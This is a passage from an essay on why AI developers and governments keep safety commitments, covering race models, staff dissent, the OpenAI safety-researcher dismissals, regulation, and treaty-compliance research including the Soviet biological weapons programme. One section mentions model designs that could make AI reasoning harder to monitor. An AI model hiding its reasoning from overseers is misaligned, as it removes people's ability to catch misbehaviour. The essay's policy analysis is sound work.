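With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Adding a third team raises it to 67 percent. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms similarly shifts its resources towards speed.

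Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when the two teams know each other's ability. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. But these teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does, so the result doesn't rule out that developers follow rules more readily when they can watch each other.

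*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high and both are racing, at least one would do better to slow down. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

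This kind of restraint doesn't depend on the law or on conscience, but it protects only the firms. Suppose that racing would increase both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI could. In Fudenberg and Koh's equations, racing must carry a risk equivalent to at least a 5 percent chance of disaster every year for the firms to profit more from staying level with safety research than from racing forever. Two firms that trusted each other completely might therefore accept a risk that the public would find intolerable.

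### Refusals without a price

The extended inequality assumes that normative cost is finite, so it misdescribes people who would not act against their conscience however large the prize. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

But OpenAI carried on without him. One employee's refusal constrains a company only if the company can't replace that person, or if most colleagues would also refuse, as Davis argued about engineers. A chief executive's refusal is more powerful. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI can't be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time. NASA's managers would presumably also have refused to launch a shuttle they expected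 to explode, but they didn't foresee the explosion.

### Customers and staff

Customers probably account for little of the imaginary developer's $3 billion. Firms seem to lose little market value when they harm third parties, and Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can't judge the safety of a complex AI system, just as they can't judge the safety of aviation software.

Staff know more, and a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about risks from AI, argues that companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent.

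Losing staff also differs from paying a fine, and from the other informal motives, because researchers affect a developer's chance of winning, so the loss grows with the prize. Suppose that skipping the safety tests would drive away enough researchers to lower the imaginary developer's chance of winning by 0.8 percentage points. With a prize of $1,000 billion, that is a loss of $8 billion, which together with the other $3 billion exceeds the $10.2 billion cost of complying. If the departures would lower its chance of winning as much as the tests would, the developer will comply however large the prize becomes.

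Amodei's story about recruits who influence the companies they turned down implies that companies do lose recruits this way, but he gives no figures. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care. Rivals might still copy the practice, just as tax executives avoid tax shelters for fear of a reputational penalty that rarely comes, but they could drop it once they learned that few recruits cared.

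In July 2026 many employees said publicly that they were worried about the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement had 1,134 signatures from staff at the leading companies when it came out. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, without asking anyone to use it yet, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

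The statement is good evidence that people inside these companies think d is too high for any one company to act alone. It is weaker evidence that staff will restrain their employers. Nobody threatened to leave, and signing carried little risk because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement themselves.

More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI later described sharper disagreement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. Some want to stop training new ones, and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if that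 hurt the company. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how common these views are.

One proposal is for companies to keep such models for internal use. Customers would then have even less chance to react to a dangerous model, and rivals would find it harder to see how far ahead a company was. The company's own staff would be almost the only people who knew enough to object.

Staff don't always use their power to push for caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because it believed he had misled its members. Transformer reports that 95 percent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned. Employees who own shares in a developer also profit if it wins the race.

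When the most worried employees leave, fewer people remain who would object to the next risky decision. By Kokotajlo's count, only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 researchers on the safety of highly advanced AI remained after a series of departures in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Two of the best-known researchers who left joined Anthropic. Such moves also strengthen a rival, which gives a company some reason to keep its safety researchers happy.

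### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had warned colleagues about new designs that might make AI models more capable but harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can sometimes catch misbehaviour by reading it.

OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it fired of leaking information about its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that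 it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Its public statement gave no further detail, Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Each of the three described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
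- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but said that he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

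All three had criticised the AI industry in public for weeks. In September Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10 percent, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he could say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI tolerated these posts, which suggests public criticism alone was not the reason for the firings. But private contact with outside researchers can threaten a company's secrets as well as its reputation, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which risk worried the company more.

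Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees act on what they believe about the risk of being fired. Similar fear seems to have kept some American workers from reporting hazards to OSHA.

A race worsens the conflict between secrecy and outside evaluation. As the prize grows, a developer's designs become more valuable to its rivals, so it has more reason to control what employees tell outsiders. But an outside evaluator may need some of the same information to find out whether a new design hides a model's reasoning.

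### When caution seems irresponsible

A manager who accepts that safety is worth some delay may change her mind if she thinks a less careful rival would win as a result. Skipping the tests then seems responsible, and her conscience gives her a reason to break the rule. Armstrong and colleagues' model includes a similar belief, called enmity, which is how bad each team thinks a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. With two teams, both take full precautions if each thinks the other's success would be half as bad as a disaster, but the chance of disaster is 50 percent if each thinks it would be just as bad.

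David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, used this argument against creating an AI regulator, saying it would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). People who want more caution share part of his premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, but he concludes that companies should still slow down.

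The argument resembles the appeal to higher loyalties that Sykes and Matza heard from delinquents, but it could be correct if the rival is less careful and close enough for the delay to change who wins. A developer rarely knows either for certain, and has an interest in believing both. Each company's haste also gives the others a reason to hurry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done.

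### The dispute over a "race to the top"

Embedding outside evaluators in a company is a good test of Amodei's "race to the top", in which rivals copy one company's precautions. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon followed.

Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says neither company has fully kept it, because each has intellectual property to protect. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic told employees not to share its models' designs with METR, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could publish. Rivals copied the promise quickly, but evaluators still can't see everything. Some of what Anthropic withholds concerns the designs that worried the dismissed researchers.

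His broader criticism is that Anthropic builds ever more powerful AI to influence the industry, and so encourages its rivals to build faster as well as more carefully. He considers even the most careful developers' precautions "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the extra caution makes up for the extra speed. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

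In terms of the inequality, a careful leader gives rivals more to lose by skipping precautions, because recruits may go elsewhere. But by competing closely with them, the leader also increases d, the chance of winning that rivals give up by taking the same precautions. Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz measures the two effects, so their disagreement depends largely on how much danger each thinks would remain if every company copied the most careful one.

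They agree that competition for a good name is not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for specific dangers, and the government could block a release. Boeing's pilots misled the FAA, so such a regulator would need its own sources of information. But a law that bound every American developer could lower d for all of them, which voluntary promises do only while each company trusts the others.

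Wiblin says a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately would have made it very hard to stop a dangerous developer. Only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to training, and would have to convince a single federal court that the risk was imminent. Any order to halt would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden most of the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed. Wiblin understands why Anthropic might not want to give more discretion to an administration that has been hostile to it, and the company has said it will rewrite the part that limits the states. Under the draft as he describes it, a careful developer could not count on the government to stop a reckless rival, and would still have to weigh every delay against the chance of losing the race.

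## Treaty studies: whether states have similar motives

A federal law could stop American developers from undercutting one another on safety, but it would not bind their foreign competitors. Only agreements between governments could bind them, and no regulator can fine a powerful state for breaking one. If states complied only to avoid penalties, they would therefore break their treaties whenever keeping them was burdensome.

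Many international lawyers believe that states mostly keep their treaties. Louis Henkin, one of the best known, wrote that nearly all nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Like Harrington's sentences about polluters, this remark became famous without much evidence. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, know of nobody who has supplied data for it, and they doubt that anyone could, because it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

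### Easy promises

Chayes and Chayes think it is sensible to assume that states tend to comply with treaties. Officials have too little time to reconsider every treaty whenever it becomes inconvenient, so a ministry usually follows the rule until someone makes a strong case against it. Governments also bargain for years over what a treaty will require, and they don't have to sign one that doesn't suit them.

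Some researchers think that a state that breaks a treaty has seldom weighed the costs and decided to cheat. The wording may be unclear, or the government may be unable to do what it promised. A government that has promised to cut sulphur dioxide must get power stations and drivers to change what they do, which takes laws, money and competent officials, whereas any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, on air pollution in Europe, is one case that doesn't fit this account. Its wording was clear and it left governments enough time, yet the more capable governments complied no better than the rest.

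Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think it proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. If states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, they will comply without any enforcement, and their record won't predict how they would behave under a demanding treaty. As an analogy, they imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras in two districts make equally few mistakes at concerts, though one district has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier music.

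Nyborg and Telle made much the same point about firms, whose compliance is puzzling only if it costs them something. Downs and colleagues use the word "depth" for the difference between what a treaty requires and what the state would have done without it. To show why depth matters, they model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating until the other retaliates. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

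Their examples suggest that many famous treaties were shallow. SALT II, an American-Soviet arms agreement signed in 1979, would have let the two sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, roughly in line with their existing plans. Countries made most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol before they ratified it. When governments wanted deeper cooperation on trade, they also strengthened enforcement. Under the old trade rules, either side in a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, approves retaliation automatically unless every member objects.

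The START treaty is an awkward case for Downs and colleagues' theory, because the superpowers agreed to cut their warheads by about 40 percent without any provision for punishing cheats. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviets might have given up the weapons anyway, since their system was collapsing. That may be right, but the theory is hard to disprove if they can reclassify a deep treaty as shallow afterwards.

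Their best evidence that states sometimes cheat on purpose comes from the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923 and limited the warships of the leading naval powers. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to blame on unclear wording or a lack of skill. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about.

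### One promise to the IMF

If states choose the treaties that suit them, researchers can't measure a treaty's effect simply by comparing members with non-members. The dispute over this problem has centred on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, so an importer, for instance, can buy foreign currency to pay a supplier.

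Between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of the years on record, while other countries did so in 76 percent. Beth Simmons (2000) allowed for differences in their economies and estimated that acceptance lowered the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points. She argued that governments accepted Article VIII to reassure investors, who would trust them less if they broke it. On this view, states face a reputational penalty much as companies do.

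von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and noticed that the improvement came early. In roughly the four years before countries accepted Article VIII, the share of them with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF encourages members to lift their restrictions first and sign afterwards. Comparing signatories with the rest is therefore like testing a drug by comparing people who chose to take it with people who chose not to.

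Von Stein used a statistical model that tries to allow for unmeasured traits, such as a government's determination to reform. Signing Article VIII made a country 13 percentage points less likely to bring back its restrictions in the first year after lifting them. After that, the effect almost disappeared. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because qualifying takes enough effort that governments likely to break the promise never sign.

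Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that expects to suffer for breaking a promise will make it only if it intends to comply, and the same expectation gives it a reason to resist temptation later. They also traced most of the gap between the two estimates to technical choices, such as how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions, rather than to governments' unmeasured determination to comply.

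They then matched 42 to 47 new signatories with non-signatories that had behaved alike for four years and were similarly open to trade and foreign capital. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than the non-signatories to restrict payments, with a plausible range of 4 to 43 points.

That range includes von Stein's 13 points, so the studies differ less on the size of the early effect than on how long it lasts and what causes it. Even the smallest estimate that Simmons and Hopkins accept is a substantial drop in the chance of new restrictions, from 24 to 11 percent. But their matching can't account for a government's determination to reform if the data don't record it. Both sides agree that signatories are mostly governments that already meant to comply. The effect on them is therefore a poor guide to how a treaty would affect a government that signed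 reluctantly.

### Nuclear weapons and other treaties

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to account for the preferences that lead countries to join, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts 13 quantitative studies with varied results and asks whether statistics can determine the treaty's effect.

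According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has left the treaty, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. Inspections, alliances and pressure from the great powers may explain much of this record, so it is weak evidence that states keep such promises out of duty.

The broadest review is much less encouraging about treaties in general. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, found 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail. One of the researchers told Nautilus that those studies covered 53 treaties. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The review found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human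 rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security.

Among the treaties outside trade and finance, only those with means of enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed signs of working better. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no such difference. Extra inspections without punishment also did little in Gujarat.

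The review's title claims more than its data can support. A treaty may have worked even if studies found no significant effect, especially where there are few good studies. Governments that intend to comply may also be the most willing to accept sanctions, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. And states can comply fully with a rule that doesn't work. Chayes and Chayes mention that countries in the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

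Treaties seemed to have their largest effects at signing. The effects were much smaller at ratification, and Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports none when treaties came into force. Hoffman and his co-authors think negotiating and signing may change governments' attitudes. The IMF data suggest that governments may instead sign after they have already changed course, which would make the signature appear to cause the change.

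### Reputation and public opinion

The success of trade and finance treaties fits the evidence from share prices that a violator's penalty depends on whom it harmed. A country that breaks a trade agreement hurts partners who can raise their own tariffs or refuse the next deal. When a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments usually lose nothing and so have less reason to punish it.

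Reputation is central to Andrew Guzman's theory of international law. In *How International Law Works* (2008), he argues that a state known for breaking its promises gets worse terms in later agreements, or no agreement. Downs and Jones had argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several separate reputations. A government that neglects an environmental treaty may still be a dependable military ally, and other states know this.

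A state's decision to comply can depend on whether it has one reputation or several. Suppose a state has ten agreements, each worth $1 billion to it, and could gain $3 billion by breaking an eleventh. It should comply if it would lose all ten as a result, but break the eleventh if only the two agreements most similar to it are at risk.

Chayes and Chayes expected a flagrant breach of a major arms treaty, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, to damage relations across the board. The ABM Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles and required certain large radars to be on the edge of the country. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes regard this as the one alleged Soviet violation of an arms treaty that was hard to dispute. The United States protested for years, but both superpowers wanted a new agreement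 enough that in 1987 they still signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

Voters can also punish a government for breaking a treaty. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022) tested this in survey experiments with Americans about the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on criticism instead of fines. Reading that other countries had criticised the United States increased respondents' support for complying. Criticism worked better when the government had partly kept its promise than when it had done nothing, and the government could weaken the effect by defending itself. Democrats responded more than Republicans.

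Like the managers to whom researchers gave vignettes, respondents could approve of compliance without giving anything up. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice, so any support that criticism created was not enough to keep it in. Public opinion can still matter in closer cases, but only where people can find out what their government has done and vote it out.

### Lawyers, legitimacy and imitation

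Many governments have something like a firm's compliance department. In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), Harold Koh describes how officials, lawyers, courts and campaigners argue repeatedly over what a rule requires, until it becomes part of domestic law and official routine. Officials can also have a personal stake in a rule. Many delegates in the first decade of the postwar trade agreement had helped write it, and Chayes and Chayes quote a historian who thought a violation would have embarrassed them.

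A legal unit in the Pentagon shows both the value and the weakness of such offices. The Reagan administration wanted a space-based missile defence, but the ABM Treaty, as traditionally read, banned tests of "components" of such a system. The administration set up the unit to check every planned test against detailed internal rules. The unit was nominally independent of the missile-defence organisation, and Chayes and Chayes say it applied the rules conscientiously.

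But the rules were secret, and the unit often approved a device because of limits on its power or design that outsiders might not be able to see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. OpenAI was in a similar position when it interpreted its own safety framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cases, the people applying the rules may have been sincere, but outsiders had to take much on trust.

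Thomas Franck argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that governments feel a pull to obey legitimate rules, meaning those that are clear, come from a recognised procedure, treat like cases alike and fit with other rules. This motive resembles Tyler's procedural justice and is just as hard to separate from other motives. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, so by Franck's criteria governments should feel only a weak pull to obey it. Yet almost every country has stayed in it, which suggests that inspections, security or habit can keep countries in a treaty that many regard as unfair.

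Governments may also join treaties because other governments have. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks call this acculturation, meaning that states copy the states around them to belong, without being persuaded or working out what they stand to gain. They accept that copying often produces commitments on paper that states don't match in practice, much like the equal-opportunity offices that Edelman studied.

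The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child may be an example. Every UN member except the United States has joined it, yet in Hoffman and colleagues' review it was the treaty most associated with harm, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. It is less clear why signing would cause harm, and countries that joined may have differed from the others in ways the studies missed.

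### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and then broke it for about two decades. By 1974 Soviet leaders had created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox and built factories that could make anthrax by the ton.

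The convention made this easier because it did not provide for inspections. It also allowed work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, and a vaccine laboratory needs much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, most of whom lived or worked downwind. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, removed hospital records. The Soviet Union had no free press that might have mapped the deaths and no independent courts where families might have sued. The official account did not change until 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had been responsible.

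The scientists also had a ready-made justification for breaking the convention. Ken Alibek, who rose to be Biopreparat's deputy head, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that early in his career a KGB officer told him about the convention and said the Americans were secretly breaking it too. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Alibek could not check the officer's claim, which, if true, would have made his work look like national defence. In December 1991 he visited former weapons sites in the United States and found no sign of a current programme. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and emigrated to America in 1992.

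Alibek wrote his account after changing sides, and it makes him look deceived rather than ambitious. The timing of his departure gives the account some support, but the Soviet Union collapsed the same month as his visit, which gave him other reasons to leave.

The most important exposure had come in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. Western intelligence services had suspected a programme but had lacked an insider of his rank. If 10,000 people had understood the secret, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, someone would have revealed it in about 63 percent of years. Instead, it took about 15 years for a senior scientist to reach the West. Employees could seldom travel abroad, and they had much more to fear than losing their jobs.

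Even then, exposure had few consequences for the Soviet government at first. Britain and the United States raised the matter with Soviet leaders in private because they also wanted to work with Mikhail Gorbachev on reform and arms control. Soviet officials denied the allegations and misled British and American inspectors who visited in 1991. Downs and colleagues cite Fred Iklé's classic article on arms control, "After Detection—What?" In this case, several years of quiet diplomacy followed detection.

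Biopreparat lacked most of the restraints that companies face. A Soviet scientist could not simply resign and criticise the programme, as Kokotajlo did with OpenAI. Newspapers could not report on it, and no court would hear a case against it. It also had no customers or shareholders to lose, since it made weapons for the state that funded it. Some of its scientists may have had as strong a conscience as any American engineer, but they had little opportunity to act on it.

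The same government, however, kept its 1963 promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so its closed political system was not the whole explanation. Other countries could detect such tests, which left it little hope of cheating in secret. This suggests that the chance of cheating in secret mattered as well as the kind of government, although the test ban also required less, since it allowed underground testing.

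### Agreements on AI

An international agreement on AI could require things that outsiders can see, such as publishing test results or passing a law. It could also govern what happens inside a developer, such as how it trains a model or whether it has paused. Obligations of the second kind are harder to verify, so they are more like a ban on biological weapons than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Even Anthropic's publicly announced delay is hard for outsiders to check.

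In a country with a free press and independent courts, most of the motives in the treaty studies can support compliance with public obligations. Newspapers can report a breach, opponents can use it in an election, and judges can enforce the rule once it is in domestic law. Researchers can also resign and speak out, though the dismissals at OpenAI may have made some afraid to.

These advantages don't guarantee compliance. In a 1998 review, Simmons notes that theories linking compliance to a country's political system often rely on the influence of liberal principles. Chayes and Chayes find it unclear whether democracies are more law-abiding. They cite a 1972 ruling by an American appeals court that Congress can set a treaty aside if it sees fit.

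Secrecy removes much of the advantage of an open system. If a government classified its most advanced AI work, voters and most judges would know nothing about it, and staff who revealed a breach could go to prison. Compliance would depend heavily on officials like the Pentagon's lawyers, who would apply rules that the other side could not read. Democracies also conceal things from treaty partners. After promising in 1972 not to obstruct Soviet surveillance of its missiles, the United States put opaque shelters over its silos while it worked on them.

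In a closed country, most of the pressure to comply would have to come from foreign governments. This can work when they can see a violation and are willing to respond, and the Soviet record on atmospheric nuclear tests is some evidence for it. If the work is also secret, they would depend on spies and defectors. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for years after the best-placed defector had described it to them.

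A government that signed an AI treaty in good faith could still break it. Private companies do much of the work on advanced AI, so the government would have to control what they did, just as it has to control companies' emissions when it promises to cut sulphur dioxide. A state without skilled inspectors could fail to do this, and its rivals might not believe that the breach was an accident.

States may largely keep their first AI agreements, especially if these require little more than exchanging information. That would be weak evidence that they would also keep an agreement to stop training more capable models. In Downs and colleagues' tariff model, more demanding agreements need the threat of harsher punishment. A very large prize for winning the AI race would also increase the temptation to cheat. If a breach put a country permanently ahead, the threat of later retaliation might not deter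 it, so other countries would need to discover the breach while they could still catch up.
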